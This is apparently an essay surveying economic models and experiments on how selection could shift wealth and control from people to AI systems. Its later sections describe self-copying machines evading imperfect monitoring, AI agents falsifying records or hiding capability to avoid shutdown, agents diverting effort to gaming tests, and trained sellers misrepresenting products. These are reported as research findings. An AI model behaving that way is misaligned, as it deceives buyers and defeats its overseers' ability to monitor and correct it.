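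Payouts to households come under the same pressure. People hold shares for reasons besides wanting to consume, such as loyalty to a company, and firms could encourage these motives so that owners accept lower payouts. A firm could also have no human owners, either because it is legally a nonprofit or because it belongs to another firm, and its payouts to households could then fall to zero. Pueyo expects such firms to outcompete those that pay households. Owners have been useful to the economy because they decide where capital goes, but automated systems already carried out half to two thirds of US share trading when Pueyo was writing.

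Better technology would also make equipment wear out more slowly, except where competition soon makes it obsolete. Governments would negotiate taxes with the firms they had come to serve. Households with minimal wages and no profits would buy very little, so almost all demand would come from firms' own investment, as in von Neumann's model.

### Are owners parasites?

A government might try to avoid this extreme by guaranteeing people part of the profits. Pueyo doubts that this would last, because people living off firms with more knowledge and control than they have would be parasites in the ecological sense. Parasites in nature die at high rates and persist only because they reproduce in great numbers. People living on profits have no such strategy, so Pueyo calls the transfer an "ecological anomaly" that competition would probably undo.

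The comparison of owners to tapeworms leaves out the owners' legal power over firms. Shareholders can replace the directors, demand dividends or sell the company. Shareholders lose this power if they can no longer tell what the firm is doing, or if courts stop enforcing it. Both could happen, but neither follows from the equation.

A dividend doesn't by itself make an owner fall behind. If the owner of the first firm puts the 10 into another firm that earns as much, their total holdings grow by 20% a year, as the second firm does. They fall behind only by the amount they spend on themselves. A firm that will never pay its investors would also find it hard to attract outside money, while its rivals could sell new shares. The first firm is still growing, and it would be in danger only if the second used its greater size to take the first firm's customers or outbid it for land and energy.

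Firms without effective owners could still become common, because people have reasons to create them. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable foundations and family trusts that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but they can largely avoid this rule, and it would hardly limit their growth if returns were many times higher than 5%.

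Such commitments would also make thrift heritable, which it has not been so far. Family fortunes tend to shrink because someone eventually splurges. In the Price equation this is a loss in the inheritance term, since the founder's habit of saving isn't passed on to the grandchildren. Trammell and Patel expect people to look for better ways of binding their heirs, and suggest that AI agents may be much easier than people to commit to a fixed policy. A firm run by such an agent could reinvest everything for as long as it existed and copy that rule into every subsidiary. Because subsidiaries would inherit the rule, selection among firms with different payout rules would then be fully Darwinian.

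### How fast the human share shrinks

The general result, from Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (August 2026), involves three rates. Suppose that human owners earn a return of r a year on their wealth and consume a fraction c of it. Their wealth then grows at r − c. If all wealth in the economy grows at g, the owners' share of it changes each year at the rate

**r − c − g**

Owners' share rises if their wealth, after consumption, grows faster than the economy, stays constant if the two grow equally fast, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. When the return on their wealth equals the economy's growth rate, their share shrinks at rate c, the fraction of their wealth they consume each year. With continuous compounding, owners who consume 2% of their wealth a year then lose half of their share in ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years, whether the economy grows by 3% or by 30%.

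However, the return and the growth rate can be equal only if the owners' consumption is tiny compared with the whole economy, since consumption itself slows growth. Suppose people own a share s of all wealth and consume a fraction c of what they own each year, while the holders of all other wealth earn the same return r and reinvest everything. Total wealth then grows at g = r − cs, and the human share shrinks at the proportional rate c(1 − s). If people own everything, s is 1 and their share stays constant, because no one else holds wealth that could grow faster than theirs.

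| Human share at the start | Years until it halves, consuming 2% a year | Years until it halves, consuming 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 231 | 92 |
| 90% | 120 | 48 |
| 50% | 55 | 22 |
| 10% | 37 | 15 |
| 1% | 35 | 14 |

The 35-year figure therefore applies to people who already own only a small share of wealth. A population that still held 99% of all wealth would lose its share much more slowly through consumption alone. Early on, consumption matters less than how firms or AI systems that answer to no human owner first acquire wealth.

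The human share would shrink faster if human investors earned lower returns than the firms that reinvest everything. With a gap of five percentage points, a small human share would shrink by 7% a year and halve in about ten years. Trammell and Patel describe one source of such gaps among people today. New firms often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

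Very fast growth makes it easier for owners with moderate wants to keep their share. A constant c implies that people who become a thousand times richer consume a thousand times as much, unlike the easily satisfied owners on Imas's island. Suppose instead that owners start by consuming 2% of their wealth a year and raise their spending by 5% a year, while the return and the growth rate are both 30%. Their spending doubles every 14 years but becomes an ever smaller fraction of their wealth, and over all future time they lose only 0.02 / (0.30 − 0.05), or 8%, of their original share. If both rates were 5%, owners with the same spending plan would run out of money after 50 years.

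### Selection for patience

Economists studied this kind of selection among people well before anyone applied it to AI. In their models, each household has a discount rate, roughly the return it requires before it will put off consumption, so a household with a rate of 2% is more patient than one with a rate of 4%. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, found that if these rates differ between households and never change, the most patient households end up with all the capital.

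The result depends on capital earning less as it accumulates. As patient households save, the return falls until it is just high enough to keep them from drawing down their savings. That return is too low to keep less patient households from doing so, and they run down their wealth. Workers could still live on their wages, but people without wages would have nothing left.

Takashi Hayashi explains that if the return on capital stays constant, households divide into two classes. Those patient enough to save at that return grow richer without limit, and the wealth of the others shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level. Full automation resembles this case more closely than Becker's. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if machines can fully replace workers, the return on capital depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year,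 and it need not fall as the number of machines grows. At a return of 30%, almost anyone who owned something would be patient enough to grow richer. The wealth of the most patient owners would still grow faster than that of the rest, and the wealth of a firm that never pays anything out would grow fastest.

Whether owners keep their share also depends on how accurate their beliefs are. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when people can trade contracts on every possible future event, only their patience and beliefs determine whether their wealth survives in the long run. Among equally patient people, the market favours those who learn correctly from evidence. Owners who made their own investment decisions would presumably lose out to AI systems with better forecasts. Trammell and Patel assume that owners would instead leave these decisions to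 AI advisers, and that everybody with the same budget would get equally good advice.

Real markets don't offer contracts on every event, and Blume and Easley show that their conclusions can fail when some contracts are missing. People's attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. Relatedly, Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth, eventually own nearly everything. Suppose that a yearly bet gains 80% or loses 50%, with equal chances. An investor who stakes everything each year earns 15% on average, but one gain and one loss turn 100 into 90, so over a long run they almost certainly go broke. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes 37.5% of their wealth each year, and their wealth grows by about 2.8% a year in the long run.

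Population growth can slow this concentration. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add to the usual model a growing population in which new people start out owning nothing. They find that less patient people then keep part of the capital in some cases. But their model assumes that labour still helps to produce output. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a family that had spent its capital could almost never earn it back.

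### What a smaller share can buy

Owners whose share of wealth shrinks lose relative power, but their consumption can still rise rapidly. If the return and the growth rate are both 30%, owners who consume 2% of their wealth each year still get about 28% richer each year. After 35 years their share has halved, but they can buy about 18,000 times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed.

Land is different because its supply is fixed. Suppose landowners receive a constant 5% of output, so rents grow by 30% a year along with the economy. People whose spending grows by 28% can then rent about 2% less land each year. The amount of a fixed resource they can buy is proportional to their share of the economy, even if they can buy far more of other goods. Pueyo makes this point against the view that even a tiny fraction of an enormous economy would be a fortune. If food still depends on scarce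 land and growth happens mostly online, people with a tiny fraction might not be able to afford enough to eat.

How soon a household reaches the limit depends on how much land it can afford to rent at the start. A household that could rent a hundred times the land it needs for food would take about 230 years, while one that could rent only twice what it needs would take 35. Households could protect themselves by buying land early. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would currently buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

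There is little sign of such a squeeze yet. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income worldwide, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share. They add that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. But if production requires a resource that is in fixed supply and hard to replace, its owners eventually receive nearly all income. Rents would then rise faster than the economy grew, and people who owned shares but no land could run short of necessities.

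### Would the law protect human owners?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people have a good chance of keeping whatever they don't spend. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares a future among far more capable robots to a country one might retire to. Pensioners there have few skills to sell. They need affordable goods and a law that protects their savings, but they don't need the locals to share their values. If robots settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people, human "retirement income" could buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

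In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson concedes that richer neighbours might outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. He also mentions horses, most of which could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep once cars arrived. But people, unlike horses, can save. With high returns and secure property, modest savings today could support many descendants. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that later generations would hesitate to break long-established contract law, because doing so might undermine the larger social order built on contracts. He admits this protection might fail in some cases.

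Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, extends the argument to AI systems that own property. The other 49 American states could easily overpower Alaska and seize its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would then feel sure of keeping their own property. If AI systems seized human wealth, each would likewise wonder whether it might be next. This reason to respect human property would remain even if people had no useful work to offer. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have the right to own property and make contracts, but their case relies more on continuing trade with people.

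Assadi describes three cases in which the argument fails. A single AI system that could defeat everyone else would have no partners to frighten. A group of AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property law to keep the peace among themselves. AI systems might also agree to respect only one another's property, though Assadi considers this unlikely if many different systems enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with people.

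That last possibility seems the most serious, because governments have often protected one group's property while taking another's. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees from their land under President Jackson hurt the United States because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers. That may be true, but settlers still trusted one another's land titles. In *Dos Capital* (2026), Mowshowitz cites Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AI to waving a note in crayon at the sea. Mowshowitz himself expects AI systems to take people's wealth in a similar way if people are slow to lose it.

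Trammell and Patel assume that human ownership persists and work out who would then become rich. Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusions follow but doubts several of their assumptions, including that people would remain the main owners of capital. He expects that if AI systems are allowed to own property, some will pursue the highest possible returns and end up with nearly everything. If they aren't allowed to, he thinks they would struggle to do business. Giving AI systems property rights might therefore make theft less likely while making a decline in the human share more certain.

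### How owners could lose without any theft

Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would lose most of their share even if the law kept protecting their property. Millidge's example is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but was a minor force within one or two centuries. The new wealth came from factories, railways and mines, often built by people who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

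Millidge argues that nobody can invest in everything, which is how aristocrats could in theory have kept up. Even today, an index fund covers established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones that few outsiders can buy into. This causes the gap in returns that shortens the halving time from 35 years to about ten.

Millidge also explains how AI systems might acquire their first wealth from people who own everything. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge farmers nearly everything beyond what the farmers themselves needed. They couldn't do the same to factory owners, who knew much better than they did what a factory on the site would earn. An AI system could likewise keep and reinvest part of the gains from a new business if it understood the business better than its investors did.

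If 1% of the value leaks to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners lose half their share after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the leak was far larger during the Industrial Revolution, probably more than half, and at that rate one round would be enough for the owners to lose half their share. The size of the leak therefore matters much more than its existence. Rounds would also come faster in a rapidly growing economy, though Millidge expects the whole transition to take many decades or even centuries. People would probably live much better during the transition than they do now.

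Shareholders could lose control of firms before they lose ownership. Like Patel, Millidge expects AI managers to know much more than shareholders, especially those with small stakes in many firms. *Keeping Capital Is the Challenge* raises the more basic problem that, if convincing fakes become easy to make, owners may struggle to prove what they own or to check that they are receiving everything due to them.

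Some readers of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong thought history supported the opposite conclusion, because the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that survived and leaves out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Many families kept a fortune after their class lost its power, but revolution and conquest destroyed others.

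Another reader objects to the premise about managers, supposing that people own most of the capital and have completely loyal AI systems as capable as any others. It would be as if the aristocrats' share of all industrialists and workers had worked to make the aristocrats richer. The owners would know as much as their rivals, and no manager would keep part of the gains. If their property rights were also secure, the human share would fall only as fast as owners chose to consume. Kulveit, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, instead expects AI systems to have the information advantage and the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

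## Can market prices hold back machines that favour their own reproduction?

People could be left with nothing to consume even if no AI system ever owned anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity, every firm maximises profit, and owners can unplug any machine. Unless buyers can tell exactly what each machine's software will do, the model's only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines.

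Economists have good reason to expect market prices to hold such machines back. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off, even if all the participants are selfish. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies a related theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to an economy without human workers. Consumers' purchases set the prices of the things they buy, and every other good, such as an engine, is priced by what it adds to consumption. If every process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit, no small change in production would give consumers more of what they value. McAllester warns that such an economy might have weak points as it evolves.

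One weak point in relying on market prices is that the first welfare theorem requires every relevant attribute of a good to have a price or an assigned owner (Perrier 2026, *Post-AGI Economies*). For a machine that copies itself, one relevant attribute is how many copies it will make.

### Machines that make machines

In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine is a unit of hardware plus the software that runs it. It lasts for one period, and each unit of its output can be either a new machine or a unit of consumer goods. The machine first makes h new machines, where h is a number set by its software, then uses any remaining capacity for consumer goods. It copies its software onto every machine it makes, so heredity is perfect except for occasional copying errors, which change h and supply the variation. The firm that owns the machine decides only how much electricity to give it. Ely and Szentes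 have in mind robots that build robots, and AI systems that help to train other AI systems.

Take a hypothetical economy with one unit of electricity, in which H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce 4HE/(E + H) units of output. (This function relaxes one of the paper's technical conditions, that the very first unit of hardware or electricity be infinitely productive. The results below don't depend on it.) People can consume whatever is left after replacing the machines:

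**consumption = 4H/(1 + H) − H**

Consumption is highest with one machine. With three machines, replacing them takes all the output.

| | Efficient economy | Machine-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 3 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total output | 2 | 3 |
| Output needed to replace machines | 1 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |
| Price of a machine, in consumer goods | 1 | 0 |
| Price of a unit of electricity, in consumer goods | 1 | 0 |

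The machine-only economy produces 50% more than the efficient one, and people get none of it.

In the efficient economy, a firm pays 1 for its machine and 1 for electricity. It then sells one new machine and one unit of consumer goods for 1 each, so it breaks even. This is an equilibrium, because no firm can do better at these prices and every market clears. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a few machines with altered software can't multiply faster than the normal ones, which replace themselves one for one.

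### When buyers can read the software

Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.2. If buyers can read its software, they can pay a different price for it, say zero. A firm that gives the machine one unit of electricity then gets 1.2 new machines it can't sell and 0.8 units of consumer goods. The electricity cost 1, so the firm loses 0.2. It does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the altered line dies out without a ban.

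Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every machine sold for 1 regardless of its software, the altered machine would earn 1.2 from new machines and 0.8 from consumer goods. That exactly covers the cost of the machine and its electricity, so the firm would have no reason to unplug it. Ely and Szentes prove only that some set of equilibrium prices keeps the efficient economy stable. Buyers have to know what the software does and also pay less for machines that make too many copies.

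Buyers who can read a machine's software will pay less for one that favours its own reproduction only if somebody wants consumer goods. In a closed machine economy, where firms want machines in order to expand, these buyers would presumably pay extra for a machine that makes 1.2 copies of itself. Transparency would then speed up selection for reproduction.

### When all machines look the same

If nobody can tell altered machines from normal ones, both sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Each altered machine leaves 1.2 copies per generation, compared with 1 for a normal machine. While the altered machines are still rare, their number grows a thousandfold in 38 generations. No firm makes a mistake, since each buys a machine that looks like all the others.

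Ely and Szentes show that this efficient economy is unstable and that the machine-only economy is stable, but they don't trace the path from one to the other. A simple version of its last part starts with one machine, already of the altered type. If owners plug in every new machine and divide the electricity equally, consumption disappears within six generations:

| Generation | Machines | Consumption |
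|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 2.49 | 0 |

Each machine makes only 20% more copies than it should, but the extra machines accumulate. As more machines share the same electricity, each one produces less, and it makes copies before consumer goods.

Owners could keep the number of machines at one by scrapping the surplus at random, and consumption would then stay at 0.8 for a while. But random scrapping removes the same proportion of every type, so machines with h = 1.3 would still outgrow those with h = 1.2. Types with even higher h would spread in turn until all the output went into making copies.

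Selection stops once there are three machines. Each has enough electricity to make one unit of output, so a machine with a higher h can't make more than one copy. A machine with h = 0.9 would make a tenth of a unit of consumer goods and its line would shrink by 10% per generation, so any machine that did something for people would disappear.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that real AI agents can also lose a trait that the market doesn't price. They ran populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all used the same language model but had different written instructions. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. Over 25 rounds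 their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. In another market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94%.

The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them could have planned to cut corners. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents died at random. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%, which could have been chance, so the copying process alone doesn't explain the fall to 10%. Unlike the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model, the experimenters could have checked the answers, but they chose not to charge for mistakes in this market.

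### When monitoring is almost perfect

Buyers will usually know something about a machine. In the most realistic case Ely and Szentes consider, they see a reading of how many new machines its producer made, with an error of at most a. Normal machines make one copy, so their readings lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. In equilibrium, buyers assume that any machine with a reading in this range is normal and pay the full price for it. If the reading is above 1 + a, they can tell that the machine is altered.

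To show that altered machines can spread anyway, the proof makes the least favourable assumption for them, which is that firms destroy all the offspring of any machine with an abnormal reading. A machine that makes h copies escapes if the error in its reading is no more than 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. The machine's fitness, the number of surviving copies it leaves per generation, is then at least

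**h × G(1 + a − h)**

For a normal machine, h is 1 and the error never exceeds a, so this product equals 1. If h rises slightly above 1, by an amount d, the machine makes d more copies, but it can be detected only if the error is within d of its maximum. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of errors is continuous, so it falls to zero at the edge of the range. For small d, the risk of detection is therefore much smaller than d, and the product rises above 1.

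The slope of the bound at h = 1 is 1 − g(a), where g is the density of the errors. Since g(a) is zero, the slope is 1, so some slightly altered machine can outgrow the normal ones however small a is. The only stable equilibrium is therefore the one without consumer goods. Hadfield and Koh describe this result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem.

### How fast altered machines would spread

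The theorem says nothing about speed. To estimate it, suppose that errors follow a triangular distribution, in which zero is the most likely error and the density falls in a straight line to nothing at a and −a. The probability of detection is then d²/(2a²), so the altered machine's fitness is at least

**(1 + d) × (1 − d²/(2a²))**

This is highest when d is about a², which gives the machine an advantage of about a²/2 per generation.

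| Largest error, a | Extra copies made by the fastest type | Advantage per generation | Generations to grow from 0.1% to half of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 10.4% | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 1.9% | 360 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.5% | 1,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.12% | 5,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005% | 138,000 |

Halving the error makes the invasion roughly four times slower. These figures assume the advantage stays constant as altered machines become common, and that firms destroy everything they catch. If firms were more lenient, altered machines would spread faster.

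With errors of up to 10%, an invasion would take 1,400 years if factories replaced their machines once a year, but less than four years if software copied itself every day. The rule of thumb for genes gives a single altered machine only about a 1% chance of taking over. Ely and Szentes avoid this problem by assuming that a small fraction of all machines is altered at the start.

### How the result depends on the errors

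The proof can fail if large errors are as common as small ones. Suppose every error between −a and a is equally likely, and a is 0.1. A machine that makes 2% more copies than normal now has a 10% chance of detection, so the bound on its fitness is 1.02 × 0.9, or about 0.92. With errors of this kind, if a is less than one half, the bound is below 1 for every machine with h above 1. The proof then no longer shows that the efficient economy is unstable. If firms actually destroyed every machine they caught, the bound would be exact and the altered lines would die out.

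The efficient economy's survival can therefore depend more on how often monitoring makes its largest errors than on how accurate it usually is. The abstract's claim that any lack of perfect transparency leads to disaster holds only for the kind of errors that Ely and Szentes assume.

The buyers in the model are also oddly trusting, because the definition of equilibrium makes everybody certain that all machines are normal. If errors in the readings followed a bell curve, any reading would be possible for a normal machine, so buyers would pay full price even for a machine whose producer appeared to have made two copies. Buyers who knew that copying errors happen would be suspicious of high readings.

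In the triangular example with a = 0.1, firms could prevent any altered machine from outgrowing the normal ones by scrapping every machine with a reading above 1.09 instead of 1.10. They would lose about one normal machine in 200. But if all machines with ordinary readings sell for 1, a firm earns as much from one that makes 1.01 copies as from a normal one. It would gain nothing by scrapping machines that are almost certainly fine, so somebody would have to require firms to do it or pay them for it.

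### Selection comes before the loss of purchasing power

In this model, the loss of human consumption results from selection rather than causing it. Most accounts of disempowerment begin with people losing their wages or their share of capital, but here people have no wages to lose and own everything at the start. In the example, they initially receive 1 per period for their electricity and buy all the consumer goods. At the end they still own the electricity and the firms, but the price of electricity has fallen to zero because no machine will use it to make anything they want.

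A basic income or a wider distribution of shares would not help here, because there would be nothing to buy. In Ely and Szentes's model, firms pay their owners everything they earn and selection acts on the software inside them, whereas in Pueyo's argument it acts on the firms themselves, and those that pay their owners less grow faster.

The model suggests that purchasing power protects people only if buyers can see the traits that matter, or if something other than prices removes bad machines. It therefore doesn't support the idea that firms will serve people's interests as long as people can pay.

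### Audits, recalls and clean copies

People in the model can pay less for a machine or unplug it, but they can't change its software. They also see only one reading for each machine they buy, and no history. In a later version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh discuss registering AI agents, keeping records of their behaviour, licensing them and inspecting the firms that develop them.

Records of a machine's ancestors could make a large difference. Suppose buyers could see the readings of its last 400 ancestors, again with triangular errors of up to 0.1. The average for a normal line would almost always be within 0.006 of 1, while the average for the fastest-growing altered line would be about 1.009. Over those 400 generations, that altered line would have grown only about sevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.7% of all machines, so the owners could still recall its machines.

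This works only if the machines can't falsify the readings. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their records. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a more basic problem. In its model, people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned, so capable systems sometimes appear less capable than they are. Aligned and misaligned systems do this equally often, so a capability test gives people no information about which ones are misaligned. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, the errors in the readings don't depend on the machine's software, so an altered machine can't hide its extra copies.

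Owners could also reinstall the original software on some new machines, chosen at random. This would weaken heredity, and altered machines would stop spreading once reinstallation removed at least as many as their advantage added. With the 0.5% advantage in the example, reinstalling the software on one new machine in 200 would be enough. Without monitoring, owners would have to reinstall it on one in six to stop a machine with h = 1.2, and on half to stop one that used all its output to copy itself. People would need an original that they knew to be sound, which is difficult if AI systems maintain it.

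Besides restoring an old version, developers can choose which AI systems to copy. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people make this choice with foresight and may select traits such as docility. Ely and Szentes leave out this kind of choice.

### Machines that respond to incentives

In October 2023, Tyler Cowen responded to an early draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting that rising costs might make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Rising costs would probably reduce the eventual number of machines, but they wouldn't stop altered machines from spreading unless they fell more heavily on those machines than on normal ones. Altered machines already spread even though the fixed supply of electricity makes each extra machine less productive.

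Cowen also thought people could offer machines better contracts. The only remedy he saw in the draft was to destroy an altered machine after detecting it. A contract can influence a machine only if the machine has goals and can change its behaviour to achieve them. Ely and Szentes gave the machines in their model a fixed h for simplicity. They expect their results to hold for machines that respond to prices, because more complicated behaviour would only give altered machines more ways to spread.

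*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows how prices could influence a machine with aims. In the model, AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. They pursue both their firm's profit and a high score on the task. If agents throughout the economy neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work then becomes more profitable at the margin, so the agents move some capacity back to it.

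A second effect works against this. The more capacity agents divert, the greater the risk of an accident that destroys part of every firm's output. The accident reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% or 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. (There is also an equilibrium at 35%, but small errors in expectations lead away from it.)

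Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are the models' guesses.

Selection might undo this price discipline. In Pinter's model, agents respond to prices because they care about profit, and their aims never change. If agents could use diverted capacity to copy themselves, those that cared less about profit would presumably spread. Much of the discipline also comes from falling wages, which would matter less as firms stopped employing people. The relative prices of different goods could replace part of that effect.

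In an extension of Pinter's model, firms can also pay to verify what their agents do. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off, but each firm ignores the risk its own agents create for others.

AI systems might also serve people because they need human help. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems suffer setbacks, and people are more likely to restore the systems that serve them. Selection can then favour serving people even though it slows growth. If AI systems become better at restoring themselves without using extra resources, the share that serves people gradually falls to zero. If self-repair takes resources, the share drops to zero abruptly once using them this way benefits the systems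 more than human goodwill does. Ely and Szentes's machines depend on people for electricity throughout, but this doesn't restrain them because owners supply it to any machine that looks normal.

### Could machines police one another?

Cowen's last suggestion was that altered machines might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. The other machines might then have a reason to resist. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether AI agents could restrain one another after people have lost all control.

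In Chassang's simulation, 100 AI-run farms grow either barley or hops and have to trade to make beer. Each farm follows a short written constitution, which a language model interprets. The farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. In each round 40 farms close, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to take them over and pass on their constitutions. The farms also revise their constitutions after every round. Farms that give more beer to people expand more slowly, so selection works against generosity.

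Chassang compared three starting constitutions over 100 rounds, with ten runs of each:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Total beer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse to trade with selfish farms | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't enforce these rules | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |

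Enforcement helped, but the strictest rule also stopped many useful trades, so people got hardly more beer than under the milder one. In all three cases the share going to people had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds.

Chassang's mathematical analysis helps explain the decline. A population of strict enforcers can drive out a few selfish farms by refusing to trade with them. But if mutations keep occurring, chance will eventually produce enough selfish farms to trade among themselves. The enforcers are then at a disadvantage, since they still give beer away and refuse most partners. With 20 farms that give away half their beer, and very rare mutations, enforcers would make up the population for only about two millionths of the time in the long run.

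In the simulation, a more flexible constitution kept the share going to people higher, and for longer, than the others did. Its followers share beer and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority, so they can survive periods when selfish farms are common.

Farms can enforce any of these rules only because they can read a partner's constitution before trading. Buyers in Ely and Szentes's model could stop altered machines in much the same way if they could read the software.

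## How do AI agents behave when they compete for customers or for resources?

The farms in Chassang's simulation traded only with one another. Language models already write advertisements, run small shops and choose products for people. Researchers have started to test how these models behave when they compete for the same buyers.

### Competing for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products. Another language model played 20 customers with different biographies, who each read both pitches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the seller only on the pitches that most customers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the customers would think of each pitch. They repeated the experiment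 with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

After training, the models competed with the original ones on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, checked what they wrote for false or harmful statements. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of contests with the original.

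| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
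| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in five of the six comparisons, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. After training, for example, Llama misrepresented about three more products per thousand. The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method behind that sales increase raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The results also depend on how the simulated customers and voters are described. When El and Zou used age, income and education instead of biographies, misrepresentation and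 populist rhetoric still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's, in 520 of 925 comparisons. This doesn't prove that they rewarded the false claims, since the training may have improved the writing in other ways. The simulated customers may not have rewarded false claims either. Misrepresentation may have risen because the winning pitches contained more of it than the losing ones, or because any extra training would have made the model less careful. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate these explanations, much as random deaths did in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

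The experiment met all three of Lewontin's conditions. The pitches varied, customers chose between them, and training passed the winners' style on to the next version of the model. The model also learned from about a thousand choices at once, which can provide far more information than whether a company survives or goes bankrupt. But the process ran for only one generation, so the experiment can't show whether deception would keep accumulating.

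The customers saw only the sales pitches and never found out what the product was really like. Like the buyers of unreadable machines in Ely and Szentes's model, they couldn't penalise what they couldn't see. El and Zou expect real users to punish some made-up claims, because users can check them elsewhere. But people with plenty of money can still reward a seller for misleading them.

### Competing for profit

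In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, according to Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

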